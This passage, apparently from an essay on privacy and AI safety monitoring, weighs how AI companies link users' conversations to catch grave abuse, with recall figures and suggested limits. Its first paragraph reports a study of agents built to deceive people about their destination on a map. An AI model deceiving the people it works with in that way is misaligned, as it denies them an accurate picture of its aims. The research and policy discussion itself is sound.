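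Researchers built agents that hide their destination on a map and tested them on 69 people who knew that the agents might be deceptive. Participants identified the true destination less reliably than with an honest agent, though it became clearer as the journey went on. The method works equally well for a criminal and a witness in hiding, so an observer who treats concealment as evidence of guilt will accuse some of the people with the best reasons to hide.

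The case for linked monitoring is that some grave harms can't be detected without it. Anthropic argues that state espionage and data extortion campaigns show up only when classifiers can examine many requests together. OpenAI makes much the same argument, and the two companies differ mainly over who should hold the text. Anthropic also imposed its 30-day rule on business customers who found it difficult to accept, which suggests that it considers the need real. Linking requests can also protect users, for example by revealing that someone has stolen their login details.

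In Isak and Dressman's test, linking sessions raised recall from about 45% to 75%. If that improvement holds in practice and one user in 10,000 is malicious, a company has to link the conversations of roughly 33,000 people to catch one more malicious user. That seems worthwhile to stop someone building a biological weapon, but is much harder to justify for spam. A company could therefore limit linking to a short list of grave harms, store components instead of text, and let old entries expire. It would miss some slow projects and every harm that isn't on the list, but it would have no reason to connect the woman's question about lithium with her question about custody.
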